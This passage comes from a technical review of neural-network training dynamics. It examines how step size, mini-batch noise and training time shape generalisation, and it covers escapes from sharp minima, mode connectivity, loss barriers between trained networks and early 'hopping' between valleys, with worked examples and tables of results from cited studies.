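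The slope of this function at y = ½ is 1/(4σ²), which is 1 at σ = 0.5 and 25 at σ = 0.1. With less noise, the network has to switch more abruptly from one training example to the next. Wu and colleagues showed that in a two-layer network, functions that change this abruptly correspond to sharp minima. SGD can't settle in a minimum whose sharpness is above the stability limit. So when the noise is small and η is larger than roughly σ², SGD can't settle arbitrarily close to the perfect solution, and the network can't memorise its training examples completely.

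The proof also works for gradient descent on the exact average loss, with no sampling noise, so it is one of the clearest cases in which the step size itself improves the solution. The argument does not involve barriers, since training with large steps would fail to settle in the copying solution even if it started right next to it.

The theorem covers one-dimensional data, two-layer networks and small noise levels, though Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond one dimension. The theorem rules out complete copying but gives little information about the quality of the network SGD finds instead, which could still be a poor generator.

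## Experiments that separate the learning rate from noise and training time

Raising the learning rate η in a sweep also raises the noise scale and the distance the weights cover. On a steady slope, that distance is proportional to η times the number of updates, and from here on "training time" means that product. The training loss usually ends at a different level too, so a gain in test accuracy may come only from a better fit to the training examples.

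Noise and time are hard to separate. Training for E epochs on N examples takes EN/B updates, so the training time is (η/B) × EN. Two runs with the same number of epochs and the same noise scale therefore have the same training time as well. The table compares several possible experiments with a run at η = 0.01 and B = 128 for 200 epochs:

| η | B | Epochs | Step size | Noise scale | Training time |
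|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 128 | 200 | × 10 | × 10 | × 10 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 20 | × 10 | × 10 | same |
| 0.1 | 1,280 | 200 | × 10 | same | same |
| 0.01 | 1,280 | 2,000 | same | ÷ 10 | same |

The top row is an ordinary sweep. Only the third row changes the step size alone, and only the last changes the noise alone.

### Better training or better generalisation

Test error is the training error plus the gap between the two. Suppose a run with a small learning rate ends with 10% training error and 15% test error, and a run with a large one ends with 3% and 11%. The large rate gives a test error four points lower, but its gap is wider (8 points against 5), so all of its advantage comes from better optimisation. If both runs reached 3% training error and still differed in test error, the difference would come from generalisation. The comparison is fair only after the learning rate has been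 lowered in both runs and they have settled.

Whether a learning-rate change appears to help through optimisation or generalisation can depend on how long training lasts. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues, 2026) compared image classifiers trained at a single learning rate with ones in which some layers' rates were multiplied by factors below 1. In 21 comparisons after 10 epochs, changes in test accuracy closely tracked changes in training loss (correlation −0.996). Scalings that raised test accuracy also tended to widen the generalisation gap, the opposite of what better generalisation would produce. After 100 epochs, the training losses of three networks were within 0.005 of their controls, and the remaining differences in accuracy tracked the generalisation gap instead. Three networks are too few to say much about this second pattern.

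They also changed the base rate. At 0.01, cutting the whole network's learning rate to a layerwise scheme's average lowered accuracy after 10 epochs in all six networks, by 2.9 points on average. At 0.1, the same cut raised accuracy in four of the six networks, and the average gain across all six was 1.8 points. An early advantage could also disappear with more training. In GoogLeNet, one layerwise scheme was 8.9 points ahead after one epoch but 0.7 points behind after 100.

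A short sweep mostly measures training speed. The batch size was 64 throughout, so these experiments can't separate the effect of the step size from that of the noise.

### Tests of the η/B rule

Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, varied the batch size and searched for the best learning rate at each one. Most of their experiments trained a Wide-ResNet, a residual network with extra channels in each layer, on CIFAR-10. They computed the batch-normalisation statistics over 64 images at every batch size to keep that source of noise constant.

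With 200 epochs for every run, the best learning rate grew in proportion to the batch size up to about 512, and test accuracy stayed the same. This matches the third row of the table, where η rises while the noise scale and the training time stay fixed. Over this range, then, larger steps did not improve accuracy by themselves. Above 512, the best rate for SGD without momentum stopped rising, and both training loss and test accuracy got worse. Smith and colleagues explained this by the stability limit. Momentum let them use larger rates, so the decline began at a larger batch size. They also found a model whose best learning rate does not grow in proportion to the batch size.

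Ahmed and colleagues tested a related prediction, that their measure of relative curvature should be inversely proportional to η/B. They presented their sweeps as confirmation, but only some of the results match the prediction. Raising η from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the relative curvature 9.6-fold on MNIST, close to the predicted tenfold, but only about threefold on CIFAR-10. Raising η from 0.01 to 0.05 on MNIST cut the curvature 45-fold instead of the predicted fivefold. They suggested that the small-step approximation behind the prediction fails at large learning rates.

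To test whether noise improves generalisation, Smith and colleagues gave every batch size the same 9,765 updates. Larger batches then had every chance to reach a low training loss. The learning rates below include the factor of ten that momentum adds, and the columns for epochs and noise scale follow from the other figures:

| Batch size | Epochs | Best effective η | Noise scale | Training loss | Test accuracy |
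|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 4 | 0.0156 | 0.232 | 93.5% |
| 2,048 | 400 | 8 | 0.0039 | 0.058 | 94.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 4 | 0.0005 | 0.017 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 32 | 0.0020 | 0.019 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 32 | 0.0010 | 0.039 | 89.9% |

When the batch size rose from 2,048 to 16,384, the training loss fell by two thirds and test accuracy dropped by 2.4 points. Neither poor optimisation nor too little training time can explain the drop in accuracy. Smith and colleagues also checked that the run with batches of 16,384 did no better with fewer updates. They concluded that mini-batch noise can improve generalisation.

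The noise scale does not explain every row, though. The run with a batch size of 8,192 had a quarter of the noise scale of the run with 16,384, yet its accuracy was two points higher at almost the same training loss. Something else must also matter at very large batch sizes, perhaps the eightfold difference in learning rate.

### More time for small learning rates

If a large learning rate helps only because it makes faster progress in a limited time, a small rate should catch up when training lasts longer. Smith and colleagues fixed the batch size at 64 and raised the number of epochs from 50 to 6,400, a factor of 128. The learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell 16-fold. The rate that gave the best test accuracy only halved, and in a version of the network without batch normalisation it did not change.

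Smith and colleagues found strong evidence that large learning rates improve test accuracy by more than just speeding up training. When they tuned the initial and final learning rates separately, the best initial rate for test accuracy stayed constant beyond 400 epochs, while the best final rate kept falling. The benefit therefore seems to arise early in training. They attributed it to an ideal noise scale, but with a fixed batch size, an ideal step size would fit the results equally well.

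### A sharp minimum that large steps leave

Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich (2022) argued in *On Avoiding Local Minima Using Gradient Descent With Large Learning Rates* that the step size matters by itself. Their theory covers full-batch gradient descent.

In a simple example with one weight, the slope of the loss is x everywhere except between 4.9 and 5.1, where it is 50(x − 5). The main minimum is at x = 0, with curvature 1, and there is a dip around x = 5 with curvature 50 and walls 0.25 high. Gradient descent starts inside the dip at x = 5.05. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, the next points are 5.025 and 5.0125, and the weight settles in the dip. With η = 0.1, the next points are 4.8, 4.32 and 3.89, and the weight goes on to the main minimum. At this larger rate, gradient descent is stable only where the curvature is below 2/η = 20. The dip's curvature is above that limit, so each step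 taken inside it lands four times as far from its centre as the last.

Their theorem generalises this to many weights, under these conditions:

- Outside the dip, the slope points towards the main minimum with at least a fixed strength μ (one-point convexity), and the curvature is at most L.
- Inside the dip, the slope points towards the dip's own minimum with a strength greater than 2L²/μ.
- The dip is far from the main minimum compared with its own width.

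If η is between 2/(strength inside the dip) and μ/L², gradient descent from a random starting point reaches the main minimum with probability 1. With a small enough η, a run that starts in the dip stays there. In the example, the large rates are between 0.04 and 1. The distance condition stops the weights from falling back into the dip. It is sufficient but not necessary, because the example does not meet it and the weight still leaves the dip for good.

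As on a parabola, the height of the walls does not affect whether the weight escapes. At η = 0.1, the weight would stay in a dip with curvature 10 and walls only 0.05 high, but would leave one with curvature 50 and walls 25 high. This mechanism therefore differs from passing above a barrier. The theorem also requires the dip to be sharp in every direction, whereas the valleys in a network's loss are nearly level in most directions. Mohtashami and colleagues do not claim that networks meet their conditions.

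They also bounded the chance that gradient descent ever lands in a given small region. Suppose μ and L are both 1, a single weight starts at random within a distance of 2 from the minimum, and the region is at least 1 away from the minimum. At η = 0.1, the chance is at most 191 times the region's share of the starting range. At η = 0.5, it is at most 4 times that share, because the weight takes fewer steps as it moves past the region.

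With d weights, the factor of 4 becomes 4 to the power d. The bound is still useful for a pit that is much narrower than the starting region in every direction, but not for a ridge right across a valley floor, which is narrow in only one direction. The result therefore does not cover the barriers of the 2018 claim.

One test used a loss function of a single weight, with a pit near the start and a sharp dip further on. Gradient descent ran from 100 starting points at each learning rate η. As η rose, fewer runs got stuck in the pit, and at the highest rates the runs also left the sharp dip.

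### Noise without large steps

A large learning rate amplifies gradient noise, so the noise alone might explain escapes from sharp minima. *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich, 2023) gives an example in which noise can't replace a large learning rate. The loss has a broad minimum at x = 0 with curvature 2 and a sharp one at x = 4.1 with curvature 900, and every gradient includes random noise of constant strength. With a learning rate η below 1/900, weak noise can leave the weight in the sharp minimum, and noise strong enough to move it out also keeps pushing it away from the region around the broad one. With η between 0.4 and 0.5 and a suitable amount of noise, the weight reaches the broad minimum from any start and stays near it.

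The example depends on the noise staying at constant strength. Noise that starts strong and then fades might move the weight out of the sharp minimum and let it settle in the broad one, and practical learning-rate schedules make the noise fade. Mohtashami and colleagues also acknowledge that their noise, which is uniform and independent of the weights, may not resemble mini-batch noise.

SGD with repeats, a method devised for real networks, uses each mini-batch for several small steps before drawing the next. Let σ² be the variance of the gradient estimate in one direction. One step at η = 0.01 moves the weights in that direction by a random amount with variance 0.0001σ². With ten steps at η = 0.001 on ten different batches, the random errors partly cancel, and the variance is a tenth as large. With ten steps on the same batch, the errors all have the same sign, so the variance is 0.0001σ²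 again.

They trained a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, averaging three runs of each kind:

| Run | Epochs | Updates per batch | Training time | Noise | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.01 | 200 | 1 | same | full | highest |
| η = 0.001 with repeats | 200, then 10 without repeats | 10 | about the same | about full | middle |
| η = 0.001 | 2,000 | 1 | same | a tenth | lowest |

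Mohtashami and colleagues published the accuracies as curves without numerical values, so only their ranking is clear. The run with repeats used the same starting weights and batch order as the run at η = 0.01. The long run at η = 0.001 had ten times as many epochs, so a lack of training time can't explain its poor result. Noise closed part of the gap, and Mohtashami and colleagues attributed the rest to the step size. The ranking was similar on CIFAR-100. Turning the repeats off earlier in training made no real difference.

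A further experiment used learning rates of 0.05 and 0.005, without momentum or weight decay. The large rate still did better, but the repeats brought no improvement. How much noise contributes in this design therefore depends on the other settings.

Ten small steps on the same batch, each at a tenth of the learning rate, reproduce the noise of one large step only in directions of low curvature. Suppose the large learning rate η times the curvature a is 1.5 in a steep direction, with no momentum and the same curvature for every batch. One large step then overshoots the minimum of the batch's loss, while ten small steps stop short of it. After many batches, the large-step run is on average about 4.5 times as high above the valley floor. Part of the gap attributed to step size may therefore come from the large step amplifying batch noise, an effect that requires both the noise and the large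 step.

### Changing the rate in the middle of a run

Mohtashami and colleagues also ran the kind of test needed to check the barrier account. They trained the ResNet-18 for 20 epochs at η = 0.001 with repeats, then continued from the same weights with full-batch descent, separately at η = 0.001 and η = 0.01.

At the larger rate, the loss spiked within the first few updates and the weights moved in a different direction. They continued along the new path even after the rate returned to 0.001 at update 400. The researchers interpreted the spike as an escape from a sharp region around a local minimum.

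One of their own measurements suggests a simpler explanation. They measured the loss along straight lines from the starting weights to later points of the large-step run. The loss rose on the way to the earliest points but fell on the way to points from much later in the run. So the straight path to where the large steps ended up ran downhill, with no barrier. The spike looks more like the catapult effect, in which the curvature is too high for the new learning rate. The run at η = 0.001 may also have had too little time to show whether it was stuck, because the published loss curves compare the two runs update by update, and small steps cover a tenth of the distance in the same number of updates.

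### Large steps without small batches

Removing the mini-batches altogether tests whether noise is necessary. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the gradient of all 50,000 images at every update. They changed the method in stages:

| Training method | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
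| SGD, B = 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Ten times longer, with a gentler schedule peaking at η = 0.4 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Plus gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Plus a penalty on the gradients | 3,000 | 94.70% |
| Plus a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Plus the penalty on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping, which shortens the update whenever the gradient is too long, kept training stable. Longer and more stable training recovered most of the lost accuracy. With clipping, the full-batch run reached a training loss similar to that of SGD, but its test error was still about 6%, against 4% for SGD, so the remaining gap is a difference in generalisation.

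Earlier theoretical work had shown that small-batch training with finite steps approximately follows the smooth downhill path of a modified loss, equal to the training loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradients. Geiping and colleagues computed this extra term over fixed blocks of images and added it explicitly to the loss in full-batch training, which closed the gap with SGD. Adding the same penalty to SGD made no significant difference, which suggests that SGD already has the penalty's effect.

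Random cropping and flipping of the images still added some randomness. When a fixed data set ten times as large replaced these random changes, full-batch training reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images. Noise is therefore not necessary for good generalisation on this task.

The result does not show that large steps are unnecessary. The best full-batch runs reached their highest accuracy at η = 0.8, eight times the best rate for SGD. Doubling η from 0.4 to 0.8 raised accuracy by 0.84 points with the penalty on blocks of 128, and lowered it by 0.1 points without the penalty. The penalty's strength is proportional to η, so it doubled too, and we can't tell from this experiment which change helped. The penalty also can't reproduce the escape in the dip example. The slope at x = 5 is zero, so the penalty is zero there too, and the dip remains a minimum.

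The kind of noise also matters. Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradients lowered accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%, and multiplying them by noise raised it only to 79.25%. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) reports a similar contrast on losses with two weights. With the same starts and settings, SGD avoided a spurious minimum, which existed only because of the particular training examples drawn, even though it was deeper and broader than the better minimum. SGD spent most of its time where the gradients varied little between examples. Noise that did not depend on the data did not have this effect.

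*The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) also analyses a theoretical setting in which a large step helps without any noise. The benefit is already present after a single pass through the examples in a fixed order. Training has not yet returned to any direction by then, so neither wandering between minima nor a preference for flat ones can be the cause. However, larger steps are not always better in noise-free training. Galli and colleagues capped the size of their full-batch steps, and this also improved test accuracy.

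### How much to credit to each

| Experiment | Step size | Noise | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, equal epochs, batches up to 512 | No benefit of its own | Held equal | Held equal |
| Smith and colleagues, equal updates | Tuned for each batch size | Helps | Not the limit |
| Smith and colleagues, up to 6,400 epochs | Either of these could explain the result | Either of these could explain the result | Explains little |
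| Mohtashami and colleagues, repeats | Most or all of what remains | Helps with momentum, not without | Held equal |
| Geiping and colleagues | Helps together with the penalty | Not necessary | More updates needed than in the first full-batch run |
| Vysyaraju and colleagues, 10 epochs | Not separated from noise | Not separated from step size | Explains nearly everything |

Training time accounts for much of the benefit of a large learning rate in short runs, but little of it in long ones. Noise helps in ordinary small-batch training, but an explicit penalty can replace it. The evidence on step size conflicts. Smith and colleagues found that η had no effect at a fixed noise scale, whereas Mohtashami and colleagues found a clear effect after imitating the noise. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko et al., 2023) attributes the benefit to the gradient and the noise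 acting together under a large-step schedule, which may be the best way to reconcile the two findings.

The conflict may also come from how the large learning rate was imitated, because repeating each batch weakens the noise in steep directions. A run at η = 0.001 with a batch a tenth of the size would match both the noise scale and the training time of the run at η = 0.01 without reusing batches. If the results of Smith and colleagues carry over to a network without batch normalisation, this run should reach the same accuracy. If it fell short, the step size itself would be responsible.

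## Barriers between finished solutions

Large steps can help by carrying the weights past barriers only if such barriers exist. One way to look for them is to train a network several times from different random starting weights and measure the loss at points between their final weights. These measurements show how high the barriers are and whether there is a path around them. Experiments that split a run partway through show how late in training SGD can still change which solution it reaches.

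### Straight lines and bent paths

The simplest map of the region between two trained networks, A and B, follows the straight line from one to the other. At a point 30% of the way from A to B, each weight is 0.7 times its value in A plus 0.3 times its value in B. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested the networks along this line. Test error in the middle reached 90% for VGG-16, the same as random guessing among ten classes. It reached 80% for a 158-layer ResNet and 66% for a Wide ResNet.

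They then replaced the line with two straight pieces that meet at a bend. The bend is a full set of weights, which they trained while keeping A and B fixed. At each update, they picked a random point on the path and used the gradient of the loss there to move the bend and lower that loss. One bend was enough to keep the training loss and test error almost constant along the whole path. The networks along the path also make different predictions. For a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, averaging the outputs of the network at one end and the network 40% of the way along gave as low an error as averaging the outputs of the two end networks.

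Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found such paths independently, with a method from chemistry. It starts with a chain of points on the straight line. Every point moves downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so it can't slide back to the ends. Where the loss between two neighbours rises too far, the method adds another point. They joined ten solutions for each type of network, and these are some of the averages:

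| Network and images | Training loss at the solutions | Highest training loss on the path | Test error at the solutions | Highest test error on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

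An untrained network has a loss of 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, so the rises are small in comparison. They are also upper bounds, because the search can miss a lower path.

Researchers call this property mode connectivity, or linear mode connectivity when the loss stays low along the straight line between the solutions. There are many low-loss paths. When Garipov and colleagues trained two bends between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, the bends ended up 29.6 apart, while the networks were 50 apart. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that join many solutions at once.

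### Why the straight line runs high

Part of the rise on the straight line comes from a trivial cause, which is that the hidden units of a network have no fixed order. Take a tiny network with three hidden units, each with an input weight a and an output weight v:

output = v₁·ReLU(a₁x) + v₂·ReLU(a₂x) + v₃·ReLU(a₃x)

A network with one hidden layer of three ReLU units has to output 1 for x = 1 and −1 for x = −1. ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network gives the right outputs if unit 1 has input weight a = 1 and output weight v = 1, unit 2 has a = −1 and v = −1, and unit 3 has zero weights. Swapping units 1 and 2 gives the same function. But halfway along the straight line between these two solutions every weight is 0, so the output is 0 and the loss (half the mean squared error) is 0.5, compared with 0 at both ends.

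There is a path between them with no rise at all, and it uses the spare unit:

| Stage | Unit 1 (a, v) | Unit 2 (a, v) | Unit 3 (a, v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Unit 3 replaces unit 2 | 1, 1 | −1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Unit 2 replaces unit 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Unit 1 replaces unit 3 | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each replacement first sets the idle unit's input weight, which has no effect while its output weight is 0, and then gradually shifts the output weight to that unit, keeping the loss at 0 throughout. Without the third unit there is no such path, because a₁ would have to pass through 0, where the network outputs 0 for one of the two examples and its loss is at least 0.25. Draxler and colleagues used an example like this to explain why barriers shrink as networks get wider and deeper. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU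 Networks* (2026) bounds the barrier between any two low-loss points of a restricted type of shallow network, regardless of how the weights reached those points.

If unit order were the only cause, reordering the units of B to match those of A would remove the rise. This works for very wide networks but not for ordinary ones. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, matched the units of paired ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the barriers remained large at normal width and at twice that width. At 16 times the normal width, going about a tenth of the way towards the other network raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average.

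Barriers measured without first matching the networks' units are therefore hard to interpret. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) measures accuracy along the straight lines between all 1,225 pairs of 50 trained transformers. Each network was about 99% accurate, but accuracy fell by at least 18 percentage points on every line and by about 56 on average. The paper attributes this to symmetries such as unit order, since the networks computed nearly the same function.

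Networks trained further from the same weights can end up very different. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) used SGD to adapt CLIP, a model already trained on images and captions, to new tasks with only a few examples each. On three datasets, there were no measurable barriers along the straight lines between the resulting solutions. On one of these datasets, the best point on the line had a test loss 0.119 lower than the better of the two endpoints.

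### When SGD settles on a destination

Xing and colleagues had guessed that runs with small learning rates find ways around the bumps beneath the training path. The existence of low-loss paths between solutions makes that guess plausible, but it doesn't prove that SGD takes such paths. The search for a path starts with both endpoints already known, and the paths that Draxler and colleagues found were at least 1.5 times as long as the straight line.

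They also recorded when, during ordinary training, the loss first fell below the highest loss on the paths. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 this happened at epoch 104 of 136, and for every architecture it happened only after the first cut in the learning rate. So if the height of the loss were all that mattered, SGD could have moved between any of these solutions for most of training.

It seems not to. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for k updates, made two copies, and finished training each with a different random order of images. They then measured the error on the straight line between the two finished copies, and counted a rise below 2% as no barrier. Since both copies start from the same weights, unit order is less of a problem. The split has to come surprisingly early for a barrier to appear:

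| Network and images | No barrier if the copies split after | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0 updates | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 updates | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2,000 updates | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 28 epochs | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 18 epochs | 20% |

When copies of the larger networks split at the very start, the error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing. Copies that split later might have had a lower barrier between them only because they had less time to drift apart. To test this, the researchers gave every copy the full training time after the split and restarted the learning-rate schedule. The results were the same.

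Together with the path heights, this result casts doubt on the 2018 claim. A ResNet-20's loss is above the passes for about three quarters of training, but after the first 3% or so, its random noise no longer takes it to a different region, even at a learning rate of 0.1. The two figures come from different training runs, but they are very far apart. If large steps carry SGD past barriers between solutions, they must do it in the first few thousand updates. That fits Barsbey and colleagues' finding that a large learning rate had delivered almost all of its benefit by update 1,000.

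*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) also reports an early chaotic phase in which extremely small changes to the weights reliably send otherwise identical runs to different minima. This sensitivity fades rapidly as training continues.

The learning rate seems to affect how early in training the final region is settled. Frankle and colleagues also trained sparse versions of their networks, with most of the weights removed. At η = 0.01, copies of sparse ResNet-20 and VGG-16 networks ended in the same region even when they split at the start. At η = 0.1, they did so only after training together for 500 updates for ResNet-20 and 1,000 for VGG-16. The full networks were also more accurate at the larger rate (91.7% against 88.8% for ResNet-20, and 93.7% against 91.7% for VGG-16). However, the sparse ResNet-20 kept about twice as many weights at the larger rate, and accuracy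 could differ for other reasons. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) also notes that small learning rates and large batches both counteract the effects of SGD noise.

### Barriers a run never meets

A barrier on the straight line from the current weights to the final weights may not block SGD, which can reach the final weights by a curved route. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) examines this line from various moments in a training run. A barrier appears soon after training starts and persists until about update 2,000 in ResNet-20, 8,000 in VGG-16 and 50,000 in ResNet-50. In VGG-16, the barrier lasts for thousands of updates after the point at which Frankle and colleagues found the destination region fixed.

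*Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) reports that several SGD runs overcame large barriers even though the loss fell steadily along the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. The paper describes its findings on this point as inconclusive.

For the learning rate, the clearest result concerns the catapult, the early spike in the loss. *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep neural networks* (2023) tests whether the spike moves the weights into a different basin by looking for a barrier on the straight line between the weights before and after it. Over a range of learning rates, the loss spiked but there was no barrier on the line, so the weights ended in the basin they started from. A barrier appeared only above a second, higher threshold.

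A larger learning rate does not always produce a larger barrier on the line between the initial and final weights. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) compares three learning rates. At 0.01, the loss rose and fell along this line, and test accuracy was the highest of the three. At 0.1 and 0.001, the loss only fell, and accuracy was lower. The weights also moved further at 0.1, so neither distance nor learning rate predicted the barrier.

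### Hopping, then freezing

Yang and colleagues tried to observe how SGD selects a solution. They trained a multi-layer perceptron on MNIST with SGD, using learning rate η = 0.05 and batch size B = 50, and continued training from many points in that run with full-batch gradient descent, which has no minibatch noise.

The flatness of an endpoint is defined here as one over the geometric mean of its ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. Two endpoints are treated as the same solution if their networks make similar mistakes. The similarity is the number of test images that both networks get wrong, divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. If two networks make 150 mistakes each and share 100 of them, the similarity is 100/200 = 0.5. The freezing time is the earliest moment after which all the endpoints are highly similar to one another.

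Averaged over 20 runs, the endpoints' test loss fell and their flatness rose until about the freezing time, then both changed much less. At most settings, the freeze had happened by the time the network first classified every training image correctly. Yang and colleagues call the early moves from valley to valley "hopping".

They then repeated the measurement for learning rates η from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes B from 10 to 500, with 20 runs at each setting, all from the same starting weights. The freezing time, multiplied by η to allow for the longer steps, increased with η/B. Runs with a higher η/B also ended further apart and in flatter regions.

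Test accuracy varied only weakly across the whole grid in this experiment. Yang and colleagues pointed out that the best of the 20 runs was better at higher η/B, but a wider spread of results raises the best of 20 even if the average doesn't change. Test loss isn't a reliable guide either, because the networks' outputs grew more extreme late in training, which raised the loss while accuracy stayed level. MNIST is an easy task, so there was little room for improvement. Yang and colleagues repeated part of the work with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

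Two endpoints whose networks make different mistakes need not have a barrier between them. If the weights drift along one long, level valley floor, full-batch descent from two points on it will stop in two places, and the networks there may well make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues did find barriers on the straight lines between the endpoints of separate runs, but after the work of Garipov and Draxler we would expect those even between solutions in one connected region. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the destination keeps changing early on and then stops changing, but weaker evidence that the weights cross barriers to get from one destination to the next.

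*Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) gives an example of two solutions with no barrier between them. A version of AlexNet was trained on CIFAR-10 with large batches, then with small batches at the same learning rate. After the switch, the loss rose at first because the extra noise shook the weights along the steep directions, then fell again as training reached a solution that generalised differently.

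### A model with two valleys

To explain the hopping, Yang and colleagues built a loss with two weights. The weight y measures progress through training, and x runs across the landscape. The loss starts with a single valley, which splits into two as y grows, with a ridge between them at x = 0. One valley is flatter than the other, but they are equally deep at each y. Further into training, the ridge gets higher and both valleys get flatter.

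The key assumption is that the variance of the noise is proportional to the curvature, as measurements on networks roughly suggest. For small steps, the average of x² around a valley floor is ησ²/(2a), where a is the curvature and σ² is the noise variance. If σ² is proportional to a, the curvature cancels, so the weights jitter by the same distance in both valleys. The variance of this jitter, Δ, is proportional to η/B.

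The valleys are equally deep, so the flatter one is wider and its floor lies further from the ridge at x = 0. Suppose the sharp floor is 0.3 from the ridge, the flat one is 0.4 from it, and Δ = 0.01, which makes the typical jitter 0.1 in both valleys. The ridge is then 3 standard deviations from the sharp floor and 4 from the flat one. The main factor in the escape rate is exp(−3²/2) = 0.011 for the sharp valley and exp(−4²/2) = 0.0003 for the flat one, a 33-fold difference, so the weights leave the sharp valley much more often.

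With twice the noise, Δ = 0.02, the ridge is only 2.1 and 2.8 standard deviations from the two valleys, and the difference between the valleys shrinks to about 6-fold. Stronger noise therefore weakens the preference for the flat valley at any given moment. Yet in the simulations, with 2,000 runs at each setting, runs with stronger noise were more likely to end in the flat valley.

The valley floors move apart as training goes on, and hopping between them ends when it becomes too slow to keep up with this change. With stronger noise, hopping continues until the floors are further apart, and the preference at that later moment decides the outcome. Yang and colleagues derived a formula in which the odds of ending in the flat valley grow as Δ to the power (γ − 1)/2, where Δ is the noise strength and γ is the ratio of the two curvatures. In the example, γ is (0.4/0.3)², or 1.78, so doubling the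 noise multiplies the odds by about 1.3. Odds of 3 to 1 would become about 3.9 to 1, raising the chance of ending in the flat valley from 75% to 80%.

The formula assumes small steps, and both valleys are stable at the learning rates it covers. The weights change valley by climbing over the ridge with the help of noise, which is the older account that Xing and colleagues argued against. The learning rate η matters only through Δ, so a larger batch would cancel the effect of a larger learning rate. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* analyses escapes of the same kind and adds that the total escape rate is the sum of the rates for each route out of a valley, so a valley with more exits is easier to leave, though with two weights there is room for only one exit.

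### How a run can hop without crossings

In 2018 Xing and colleagues found that almost no updates crossed a barrier. In 2026 Yang and colleagues found that training often moved from one valley to another, but the two results are compatible.

The crossing count is based on the loss within a single update, while the branching experiment is based on where training would end up hundreds of updates later. Two points can be one small step apart even if noise-free training runs started from them would end far apart.

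The weights may also change sides before the barrier exists. In the two-valley model, the ridge has no height where the valleys split, and it grows from there. Individual simulated runs crossed the line x = 0 many times early on, when the ridge was low, and stopped crossing as it rose. The barriers on the lines between finished networks are at their full height, so they don't show how high the barrier was when the weights settled on one side.

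The crossing count can miss a ridge that the weights cross. Suppose an update bounces from one steep wall to another, which by itself would make the loss dip by 0.06 in the middle of the step, close to the average height that Xing and colleagues measured in the first epoch. In a gentler direction, the same update passes over the crest of a ridge, and the part of the ridge within this step is 0.01 high. The loss at mid-step is then 0.05 below its value at the ends, so this does not count as a crossing under the 2018 definition, even though the weights are now in a different valley.

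The 2018 count is still valid as a measurement under all three explanations, but they weaken Xing and colleagues' conclusion that SGD moves around without needing to cross barriers.

### Barriers made of curvature

Di Carlo and colleagues argue that curvature keeps SGD from wandering along the low, nearly level paths between solutions. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and connected them using the method of Draxler and colleagues. The loss along the paths was as low as at the ends and often lower, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the sum of all the eigenvalues both rose sharply away from the ends.

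A loss with two weights shows why that matters:

V(x, y) = ½g(y)x²

Here y runs along the floor, x runs across it, and g(y) is the curvature of the walls. The floor, x = 0, is perfectly level. We then add random noise with temperature T, which is roughly proportional to η/B.

1. At a given y, the noise spreads x around the floor, and the average of x² settles at T/g(y).
2. The slope of the loss along y is ½g′(y)x², where g′ is the rate at which the walls steepen.
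3. Putting in the average of x² gives an average slope of ½T·g′(y)/g(y).
4. That is the slope of the function ½T ln g(y).

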